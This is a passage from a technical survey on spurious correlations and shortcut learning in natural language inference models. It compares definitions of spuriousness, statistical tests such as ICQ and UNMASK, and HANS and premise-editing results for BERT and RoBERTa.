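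*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses a similar example to show that an odds ratio of 1 for every word does not prevent shortcuts. The four training texts are "very good" and "not bad", both positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model could reach perfect training accuracy either by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. But a model that memorised "very good" as positive would get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but in an exclusive-or task it would also leave nothing to learn.

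### Is every association spurious?

Researchers often call a cue like negation "spurious", but they mean different things by the word. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two variables and it arises from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine learning papers and found causal definitions in only 4%. The most common definition, in 44%, was that the correlation does not hold on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%), or that a person would not use it (18%), and some papers combined several of these. Whether "not" counts as spurious depends on the definition. The word is relevant to whether two sentences conflict, and people use it to decide, but its association with contradiction could easily be stronger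 or weaker in another dataset.

Gardner and colleagues take the broadest position, that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which all labels are equally likely given any single feature. In their example, the word "amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately, but they object that it lets a model score well on a test of understanding without combining the meanings of the words.

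In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza isn't great". The verb phrase and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the subject has no effect on it. Eisenstein uses this example to distinguish three ways a word can become associated with a label.

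The subject can be associated with the sentiment because the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein gives the favoured combinations (positive pizza and negative sushi) a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two (1 − α)/4 each. With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, compared with 20% of the sushi reviews, and the odds ratio is 16. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review leaves its sentiment unchanged. Once the rest of the sentence is known, the subject adds no information about the sentiment. The association could also reverse among reviewers with other tastes.

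Negation can be associated with sentiment because people negate more often in one kind of review. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews with a plain verb ("is great") and β₋ the share of negative reviews with one ("is disappointing"). The rest use a negated verb, as in "isn't disappointing" (positive) and "isn't great" (negative). If β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.8, the odds ratio between negation and negative sentiment is (0.2/0.8) / (0.05/0.95) = 4.75.

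The adjective is associated with the sentiment because most sentences aren't negated. With the same two values, a favourable adjective has an odds ratio of (0.95/0.05) / (0.2/0.8) = 76 for positive sentiment. The ratio would be 1 only if reviewers negated their sentences exactly often enough to cancel the association.

Negation and the adjective are both uninformative on their own only if β₊ = β₋ = ½, meaning that half the reviews in each class contain a negation. Hardly any real text would meet this condition. Even then, changing either one reverses the sentiment, as in the exclusive-or example. Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues' criterion differs from the causal one, since a word like "pizza" can be associated with a label that doesn't depend on it, while the label can depend on a perfectly balanced "isn't" that has no association with it. He recommends focusing on associations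 where changing the word would not change the correct label, and argues that finding them requires knowledge of the task, not just counts.

Eisenstein's argument is a convincing reply to the word "all". It does not undermine Gardner and colleagues' statistical test, which still finds associations a model could exploit. It also does not settle what to think about negation in NLI. Eisenstein points out that neither criterion gives a reason to suspect the negated verb more than the adjective, though most people would say only the adjective is about sentiment.

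### "Titanic" and "not"

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish between features by asking how the correct label would respond to a change. They borrow two quantities from the study of causation:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature.
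- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if somebody added the feature.

Both depend on the rest of the sentence, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

"Titanic" may be associated with positive reviews because a dataset contains many favourable reviews of a famous film. Replacing "Titanic" with another film's title, or adding "Titanic" to a review, almost never changes the sentiment, so PN and PS are about zero. A good model's output should not change under these edits either.

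The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" are labeled contradiction, but that label would no longer hold if "also" replaced "not". The word "not" is necessary here, and a model that ignored it would be making a mistake. A model is at fault if it predicts contradiction whenever "not" appears, whatever the other words are. But "not" isn't necessary in every context. Joshi and colleagues also give the premise "The woman was happy" with a hypothesis in which the woman angrily remarks that something "will not work". The anger conflicts with the premise, and "not" makes no difference.

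To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, used RoBERTa-large to fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. If they used 20 examples per feature, the estimate for negation represents 16 of 20 examples, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.92. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish negation from punctuation, but not from word overlap.

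They also place negation among the features with low sufficiency but report no estimate of its PS, which may not be very low in NLI. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis such as "There are animals outdoors" usually produces a contradiction, while adding it to a neutral hypothesis usually leaves the label neutral. If neutral and entailed pairs are equally common, PS could be near a half.

Joshi and colleagues note that a feature can be associated with a label both because of the task itself and because of how the data was written. In NLI, negation words go with contradiction partly because negating a sentence can make it conflict with another, and partly because workers found negation an easy way to write a false sentence. The odds ratio of 2.86 combines these two effects, and they cannot be separated using the two-by-two table alone.

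### Which definitions concern the data and which a model

Ravuru and Srivastava define a label y and an attribute a as a spurious pair if p(y | a) ≠ p(y) in the training data. This definition is close to Gardner and colleagues' and does not refer to models. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a conditional association, meaning that a spurious feature adds information about the target beyond the "core" feature during training, but not when the model is in use. By that definition, if the content of each example fully determines its label, a cue is not spurious, because it adds no information even in training. But the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' simulation was such a cue, and the classifier still depended on it.

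*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. If Z is that aspect and X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z, a model f is counterfactually invariant to Z when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

| Source | "Spurious" describes | What a check requires |
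|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava; Gardner and colleagues | Data | Counts of features and labels |
| *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* | Data in training and in use | Both kinds of data, and a decision about which feature is "core" |
| Eisenstein (causal sense) | Data, and how the correct label arises | Knowledge of what the label depends on |
| Joshi and colleagues | Correct labels of changed examples | People to label the changed examples |
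| Veitch and colleagues | A model | The model's outputs for changed inputs |

Only the definition in the last row requires a trained model. "Titanic" can be spurious under all the other definitions even if a particular model gives the same output whichever film a review names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is a spurious correlation that a model bases its decisions on.

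Ordinary datasets rarely contain two versions of an input that differ only in Z, so Veitch and colleagues derived a condition that researchers can check without them. The condition depends on how the data arose. Where the label came first and shaped the text, as when NLI workers wrote a sentence to fit a requested label, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same correct label. A model that fails this check is not invariant, but a model that depends on Z can still pass, for example if Z raises the probability of a label in some sentences and lowers it in others so that the effects cancel out.

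## Comparing a model's behaviour with and without the cue on ordinary test data

The easiest way to look for signs that a trained model relies on a cue is to compare its predictions on existing labelled examples that contain the cue and examples that don't, because this requires no writing or relabelling. But the two groups contain different sentences, so they may differ in much more than the cue.

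### ICQ's accuracy test

*Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) presents a tool of this kind, ICQ ("I-see-cue"), which examines the data and the model in separate steps.

In the data step, ICQ selects the training and test examples that contain a feature, such as a particular word in either sentence, and calculates a "cueness" score:

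cueness = MSE / exp(JSD)

MSE is the mean squared difference between each label's frequency in the training examples with the feature and its frequency under an even split. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the label distribution of those examples differs from that of the test examples with the feature. A feature scores highly if its examples lean towards the same label to a similar degree in both sets.

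Huang and Zhu define the MSE with counts but publish the scores as percentages, which suggests that they used shares. In that case, a feature would score 22.2% if all its examples had the same label. "Never" scores 10.4% in MNLI, which would mean that about 79% of the examples with "never" are contradictions, if the rest are split evenly between the other two labels. "No" scores 9.0%, which would mean about 76% under the same assumption.

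In the model step, ICQ calculates an accuracy gap:

Δ = accuracy on test examples with the feature − accuracy on all other test examples

Huang and Zhu treat a positive Δ as evidence that the model uses the feature, and the size of Δ as a measure of how much. They trained four models on each of ten datasets. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points, and each model's accuracy on the whole test set.

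| | fastText | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for "no" in MNLI | 19.5 | 20.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Gap for "never" in MNLI | 29.2 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Gap for "no" in SNLI | 18.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy on MNLI | 47.2% | 54.6% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy on SNLI | 54.4% | 87.4% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

All four models learned from the same MNLI pairs, so no statistic calculated from the dataset could have predicted that their gaps for "no" would range from 1.2 to 20.2 points.

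ESIM's large gaps on MNLI probably come more from this particular trained model than from the architecture. The ESIM model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 59.3% on just the hard part of matched MNLI, while Huang and Zhu's scored 54.6% on the whole test set. When Huang and Zhu removed the premises from the test examples, their ESIM model still scored 54.6%, whereas BERT's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 36.7%, so their ESIM model had apparently learned almost nothing from the premises. On SNLI, ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 59.6% without the premises, and its gap for "no" was only 3.3 points.

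A model's overall accuracy also limits how large its gap can be, so an accurate model will tend to have smaller gaps whatever it relies on. Because few MNLI examples contain "never", RoBERTa's accuracy on the others must be close to its overall 87%. A perfect score on the examples with "never" would therefore give a gap of only about 13 points. The limit is about 17 points for BERT and 53 for fastText.

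The figures do not establish a difference between BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the larger gap for "no" and "never", but BERT has the larger gap for the other three MNLI cues ("nothing", "any" and "anything"). For each cue, the two models' gaps differ by between 0.7 and 4.0 points. Huang and Zhu do not give margins of error or the number of test examples behind each gap. If 200 test examples contained a word and a model labelled 90% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy would extend about 4 points either way.

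Huang and Zhu also added up the absolute gaps for 46 cues across all ten datasets and ranked RoBERTa as slightly more robust than BERT. RoBERTa's total was 216.2 and BERT's was 227.7, or 4.7 and 5.0 points per cue. Because the sum ignores signs, chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

### An accuracy gap in a model that never uses the cue

Suppose a model predicts labels only from the meaning of the two sentences. It labels 95% of easy pairs and 70% of hard pairs correctly, whatever words they contain. Suppose also that workers who wrote "never" mostly produced blunt contradictions, so 80% of the pairs with the word are easy, compared with 40% of the others.

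| | Easy pairs correct | Hard pairs correct | All pairs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "never" | 152 of 160 | 28 of 40 | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Without "never" | 380 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |

The gap is 10 points, about the same as BERT's and RoBERTa's gaps for "never" in MNLI. But rewriting the 200 sentences to say the same thing without "never" would not change any of the model's answers. The model doesn't rely on the cue at all, yet by ICQ's accuracy test it would count as exploiting the word.

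Comparing accuracy with and without a cue can also miss a cue that the model uses. Suppose half the examples with a cue are contradictions, and the cue makes a model more likely to predict contradiction. The model correctly labels 80% of the examples without the cue. Among examples with the cue, it correctly labels 95% of the contradictions and 65% of the others, which also averages 80%. The accuracy gap is zero even though the cue strongly affects the predictions. Negation words in MNLI come close to this situation, since about 53% of hypotheses that contain one are contradictions.

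ICQ's second test deals with this problem by balancing the labels. It takes the test examples that contain the feature and duplicates random examples with the less common labels until all labels are equally frequent. It then compares the model's predicted labels on this balanced set with the labels of the training examples that contain the feature. With three labels, a perfect model would predict contradiction a third of the time on the balanced set. For "no" in MNLI, Huang and Zhu found that fastText and ESIM predicted contradiction more often than it occurred in the training examples with "no". The predictions of BERT and RoBERTa followed the training distribution only moderately.

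The two tests can disagree. In ROCStories, where the model decides whether an ending fits a short story, BERT had an accuracy gap of 10.9 points for the word "threw", but it predicted the labels about equally often on the balanced set. Huang and Zhu gave BERT "the benefit of the doubt", which seems right because the accuracy gap probably has another cause if the word does not make the model favour a label.

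Copying examples does not add information, however. If 152 of 200 examples with a word are contradictions and each of the other two labels has 24, balancing the set means repeating each example with those labels about six times, so a single unusual sentence counts about six times. The test also has no comparison group without the cue, so a model that predicts contradiction too often for all kinds of sentences would look as if it were responding to "no".

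### UNMASK's screening test

Ravuru and Srivastava include such a comparison group in UNMASK. Their screening test uses conflicting examples, which contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it is associated with. For the negation words, these are entailed and neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. The test compares two rates:

- r₁, the share of conflicting examples for which the model predicts the associated label
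- r₀, the share of examples without the cue for which the model predicts that label

Ravuru and Srivastava do not say whether r₀ excludes examples for which the associated label is correct. It presumably does, because an accurate model would otherwise predict the label for about a third of the examples without the cue, and few cues could produce a higher rate. With those examples excluded, every prediction of the label is a mistake, so the easy contradictions that produced the gap in the invented table cannot affect the result.

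A cue passes if r₁ is significantly higher than r₀ in a one-sided test at a level of 0.01, which requires a z of at least 2.33:

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples in the two groups, and r is the rate in both groups combined.

All ten MNLI cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screening ruled out no cues and showed no difference between the models. However, some of the ten later failed when Ravuru and Srivastava removed them by editing.

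A cue can pass this test without affecting the model, for example when it occurs together with a cue that does affect it. The MNLI pair about temples in Nepal contains four of the ten cues, and every example with the rare cue ("all" with "no" and similar pairs) also contains a negation word.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts contradiction for 12% of the entailed and neutral pairs with a negation word and 4% of those without one, and "always", "all" or "every" in the premise makes no difference. The comparison group for the rare cue is nearly all the other entailed and neutral pairs, of which about 14% contain a negation word:

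- r₁ = 12%
- r₀ = 0.14 × 12% + 0.86 × 4% = 5.1%

With 250 conflicting examples and a very large comparison group, z would be about 5, so the rare cue would easily pass. A better comparison group would be pairs that have "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis but none of the three words in the premise. The model's rate for those pairs would also be 12%, so the difference would disappear.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that confounds could explain a high rate on conflicting examples, and they use the screening only to choose which cues to test by editing. It is unclear how many examples they screened. If they screened the same 5,000 examples they searched for cues, only a handful would be conflicting examples with the rare cue, too few for the z-test's approximation to be reliable. The full MNLI training set would contain a few hundred such examples.

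Either way, the examples come from the training data, which a model can memorise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that image classifiers often labelled all the conflicting examples in their training data correctly because of overfitting, but that some got nearly all such examples wrong on test data. A cue that fails a screening on training data might therefore still affect a model's predictions on new examples. Memorisation cannot explain why all ten cues passed, though, since it would have made passing harder.

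Ravuru and Srivastava divided held-out MNLI pairs into six groups by label and by whether they contained a negation word. The models did worst on neutral pairs with negation, with an average accuracy over three seeds of 62.1% for BERT and 71.3% for RoBERTa. We would expect this if negation made both models favour contradiction and affected BERT more. But the group contains only 87 pairs, so the difference between the models is eight pairs. The accuracies also do not show how many of the mistakes were predictions of contradiction, and the models may have done worse because neutral pairs with negation are hard to interpret.

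### A permutation test for many words at once

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) looked only at examples that contain a given word and compared the model's accuracy on those with the word's usual label to its accuracy on those with a different label. They reason that if the model has not learned the association, its mistakes should be spread evenly over the two sets.

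They check this with a permutation test, which keeps the size of each set and the total number of correct answers fixed and includes every way of distributing the correct answers among the examples. The p value is the share of these arrangements in which the usual-label set has at least as many correct answers as it actually had.

For example, suppose a model is right about 19 of 20 usual-label examples and 6 of 10 conflicting ones, a total of 25 correct answers out of 30. With C(n, k) again the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance of 19 or more correct answers in the usual-label set is:

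[ C(20, 19) × C(10, 6) + C(20, 20) × C(10, 5) ] / C(30, 25) = 4,452 / 142,506 ≈ 0.03

The stronger the association between a cue and a label, the fewer conflicting examples ordinary test data contains. For a single strong cue, there may be too few to show whether a model depends on it. In the SNLI training set, the word "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. The test set is about one fifty-fifth as large, so at the same rate it would contain less than one conflicting example.

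Serrano and colleagues therefore pooled many words. For each label, they chose the 50 words with the highest z-statistics in the training data, leaving out very common words such as "the". They combined the usual-label examples of all these words into one set and the conflicting examples into another, so they needed only one test per model instead of about 150. An example with words that point to different labels can belong to both sets, which makes the two accuracies more alike and a difference harder to detect.

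They tested RoBERTa-large models with three seeds per dataset, and LSTMs, older neural networks that had no pre-training. The datasets were SNLI, QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (which asks whether two questions are duplicates).

| | RoBERTa-large, three seeds | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻²³ or less | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| QNLI | 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
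| QQP | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ or less | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ |

On SNLI, chance cannot explain why the RoBERTa-large models did better on the usual-label examples. On QNLI, the strength of the evidence varied with the seed, and it was very strong for one model but weak for another trained on the same data.

Serrano and colleagues did not run the test on MNLI, where single words are less strongly associated with labels than in SNLI. Among MNLI examples containing a given word, each label's share differs from an even split by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.7 points in SNLI.

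A very small p value, like a high z-statistic, does not mean a large effect, so we can't conclude from the table that the LSTM relies on cues more than RoBERTa-large does by any particular amount. A pooled result also doesn't show which words are responsible.

Mislabelled examples can also produce a tiny p value when the model does not rely on the cue. In an invented test set, 1,000 examples contain the cue word, and 980 of them should have the usual label while 20 should not. If 2% of the labels are wrong, about 20 of the 980 end up in the conflicting set and make up half of its 40 examples. A perfect model that ignores the cue would score 100% on the usual-label set and 50% on the conflicting set, and the permutation test would give a p value of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

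The SNLI test labels are majority votes, so they are cleaner than a single writer's labels, but some conflicting examples may still be odd. Serrano and colleagues mention "favorite", which is strongly associated with neutral in SNLI. The premises describe photographs, which rarely show what somebody's favourite thing is, so a pair with "favorite" and a label other than neutral is unusual. They suggest that some of these pairs are of lower quality, which could be one reason why models they trained on reweighted data still appeared biased.

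The test also assumes that the model does not predict any one label too often. A model that predicts contradiction too often will do better on contradictions than on other pairs, with or without "nobody". Pooling words associated with all three labels should reduce this problem but may not remove it, because the labels do not contribute the same number of examples.

### Easy and hard subsets

Researchers can also split a test set by which labels each example's cues point to, as Ross, Peters and Marasović did for SNLI in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022). An example is "easy" if its cues point only to the correct label and "hard" if they point only to wrong ones. Ross et al. counted a word as a cue if its z-statistic for some label was above 2. They also counted high word overlap, where at least 80% of the words in the hypothesis appear in the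 premise, for a total of 3,496 cues.

Ross and colleagues' split into easy and hard examples can include word overlap as a cue because, unlike Gururangan and colleagues' split, it does not depend on the mistakes of a hypothesis-only model. But with thousands of cues, most sentences contain some that point to the correct label and some that do not. Ross and colleagues excluded these mixed examples, which left 76 easy and 333 hard ones from a test set of about 10,000.

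They use the difference between the two accuracies to measure reliance on the cue. For BART-large, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on 1,000 SNLI examples, accuracy was 73.8% on the hard subset and 14.7 points higher on the easy one. The standard error of the difference across five seeds was 1.5 points. This reflects variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty from having few test examples. If we treat the 76 and 333 test examples as random samples, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 23 points for the difference.

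The difference is therefore probably real, but as with Gururangan and colleagues' split, it cannot be traced to a single cue. The easy examples may be easier for other reasons. An example counts as easy only if none of its words points to a wrong label, and short, simple sentences are more likely to meet that condition.

Comparing two models on the same subsets reduces the problem, because the sentences are the same for both. Ross and colleagues tested whether training a model to explain its answers reduces its reliance on cues. When they trained BART-large with explanations written by people, the gap fell by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so the change could easily be chance. Even a clear fall would not by itself show that the model relied less on cues, because a model that gets better at interpreting hard sentences will also have a smaller gap.

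### Checking whether the examples differ in difficulty

*Think Twice* (2023) measures how much a question-answering model relies on a feature by comparing the model's performance on two groups of examples. It warns that one group may be naturally harder, and recommends checking this by calculating the same difference for people, using questions that more than one person has answered. For most of the features the paper examined, people did about equally well on both groups. The exception was answer length, where people did worse on one group and most models showed a similar difference.

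Researchers could make the same comparison for "never" in MNLI, since each test pair has labels from five people. If individual annotators agreed with the majority 10 percentage points more often on pairs with "never", a 10-point gap for BERT would be weak evidence that it relies on the word. If they agreed equally often on pairs with and without "never", difficulty would be a less likely explanation for the gap, although a pair that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

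Researchers can also compare only examples that are alike in other respects. In the invented table, the model labels 95% of easy pairs and 70% of hard pairs correctly, whether or not they contain "never", so the gap disappears within each group. Real pairs are not marked as easy or hard. Researchers can instead match them on label, sentence length, word overlap and the presence of other cues, but each condition leaves fewer examples, and the pairs may still differ in ways nobody has measured.

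## Test sets in which the cue points to the wrong answer

Ordinary test sets contain few examples that conflict with a strong cue, so some researchers write such examples themselves. The best-known collection is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests whether models label sentence pairs by any of three simple rules about word overlap rather than by what the sentences mean. Each rule predicts entailment when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in a certain way, and each gives the wrong answer for the pair beside it in the table.

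| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

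For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs are unlikely to explain a model's mistakes.

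In MNLI, the overlap rule is usually right. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, a precision of 89%. If a third of the roughly 393,000 training pairs are entailed, the odds ratio is about 17 and the coverage is under 2%. Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those 133 right by learning a separate rule about negation and still follow the overlap rule everywhere else.

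McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including ESIM and BERT. All four labelled almost every HANS pair as entailment, and in most cases they got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs right. BERT did somewhat better than the others on lexical overlap, but its results varied by template. It was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of the time when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

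### BERT and RoBERTa on HANS

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test in 2026 on the BERT and RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned on MNLI. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds. The figures for all entailed and all non-entailed pairs can be calculated from the others.

| HANS pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1.4% | 30.2% |
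| Constituent, not entailed | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| All non-entailed | 5.4% | 50.5% |
| All entailed | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |

A model that labelled every pair as entailment would score 50% overall, and BERT labelled nearly every pair that way. RoBERTa was trained on the same MNLI pairs but got most of the lexical-overlap pairs right.

Part of the difference may come from how Ravuru and Srivastava trained the models. Both models went through the training data up to five times, but BERT processed 1,024 examples per update and RoBERTa 450, so BERT's weights were updated at most about 1,900 times and RoBERTa's at most about 4,400. BERT's settings also include a warm-up of 2,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. If those steps are updates, as is usual, BERT's training ended before the learning rate reached that value.

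Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained both models with identical settings and far more updates, about 37,000 each. Their RoBERTa got 48.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, close to Ravuru and Srivastava's figure, but their BERT got 29.3% right instead of 5.4%. The gap was therefore 19 points, instead of 45 as in the 2026 study. Training BERT for 20 passes instead of three raised its score only to 32.6%, so training time probably doesn't fully explain RoBERTa's advantage. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the training settings, and HANS scores vary between seeds.

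### What failure and success on HANS can show

A model that guessed at random would get at least half of the non-entailed pairs right. When a model gets only 5% right, something about the pairs must be pushing it towards entailment. Word overlap is the obvious candidate, but HANS does not include versions of the same pairs without the overlap. For the doctors and the lawyer, such a version could use the hypothesis "An attorney paid the physicians a visit", which the premise doesn't entail either. If a model labelled this pair entailment too, it would probably be confusing who visited whom, whether or not the words overlap.

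McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the three rules. They doubt that BERT is unable to tell subjects from objects, because it had done well on grammatical agreement tests that require this distinction. Its failures also became less severe when they added HANS-like examples to the training data.

Success on the non-entailed pairs is harder to interpret, because a model can achieve it by favouring non-entailment. For example, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuned models labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs entailment. When the researchers added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text, the models labelled about 87% of the pairs non-entailment. Since half of the pairs are entailed, a model that does this must get at least 73% of the non-entailed pairs right, but it can get at most 27% of the entailed ones right.

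A milder form of the same problem affects methods meant to make models rely less on cues. Rajaee and colleagues tried product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a weak model that is supposed to pick up the cues. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose by only 3 points, so much of the apparent improvement came from predicting entailment less often.

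A model could score high on both halves and still rely on overlap, because a cue can change its probabilities without changing its answers. In their editing tests, Ravuru and Srivastava found that both BERT and RoBERTa respond to word overlap, even though RoBERTa scored 80.5% on the lexical-overlap pairs. HANS also cannot show whether a model uses cues it was not designed to test, such as negation words in the hypothesis.

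### Low overlap as a cue for non-entailment

If high overlap is associated with entailment, low overlap must be associated with non-entailment, and a model can learn that association too. HANS cannot show whether a model has learned it, because all its hypotheses contain only words from the premise. Rajaee and colleagues therefore tested their MNLI models on SNLI pairs grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy for some of the groups.

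| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

At low overlap, both models often missed entailments but rarely missed non-entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. All three training methods they tried improved BERT's score on the non-entailed HANS pairs but barely reduced this bias.

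We would expect this pattern from a model that treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, but differences in difficulty could also produce it. Recognising that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" requires knowing that couples are people and that grass is usually outdoors. Non-entailed pairs with no shared words are often easier because they describe two quite different activities. Rajaee and colleagues did not compare pairs of equal difficulty, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

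RoBERTa's lead over BERT on non-entailed pairs is 19 points on HANS but only 4 in the top row of the table. Labeling errors in SNLI could be hiding a larger difference, so the 4-point lead is weak evidence that the HANS gap has little to do with natural sentences. SNLI has very few non-entailed pairs with full overlap. Gururangan and colleagues' figures of 8.8% for entailed hypotheses and 0.2% for the others imply about 16,700 entailed pairs and 760 non-entailed ones. If 2% of the entailed pairs had the wrong label, about 330 of the 760 would actually be entailed.

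### Changing the premise so that the label changes

HANS tests a cue that depends on both sentences. To find out whether cues in the hypothesis override the premise, researchers can keep the hypothesis and edit the premise so that a different label is correct. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this by hand for 300 SNLI examples. In one original premise, a girl is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

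They chose examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a fastText model given both sentences had labelled correctly, because these are the most likely to contain cues. A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it mislabels the edited version of every example it had labelled correctly. The fastText model labelled 16% of the edited examples correctly.

Srikanth and Rudinger then tested a RoBERTa model trained on complete SNLI pairs. The table gives its accuracy for each change of label, with 50 examples per change.

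| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so this model clearly used the premise. The 90% is particularly relevant to contradiction cues because it comes from 50 hypotheses that were written as contradictions, and a model could often have guessed their original label without the premise. RoBERTa still recognised 45 of them as entailed once the premise supported them. However, Srikanth and Rudinger did not select examples for negation words, so the result does not show how the model treats "not" or "never".

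They describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for neutral examples that became entailments. With 50 examples, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 56%. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details such as purposes and adjectives, and these may have remained as cues to the neutral label. But the new premise also has to support every one of those details, so the edited pairs may just be hard. The same uncertainty applies to the drop from 91% on the ordinary test set to 73% on the edited one.

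Srikanth and Rudinger's results support their conclusion that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but not proof that it does. When they repeated the experiment on a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa again got about 75% of the edited examples right. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the study to support their claim that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a feature. The support is indirect, because Srikanth and Rudinger calculated no odds ratios and did not test individual cues. A model can also use the premise and still give some weight to a cue in the hypothesis.

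### Replacing the premise with an unrelated one

Hand editing limits the number of examples. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. A random premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. A changed label was right for all 50 altered MNLI pairs they checked. They left out SNLI because its captions often mention the same kinds of people, and neutral was correct for only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked.

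The test uses only examples for which the model originally predicted entailment or contradiction. With five random premises for each, the score is:

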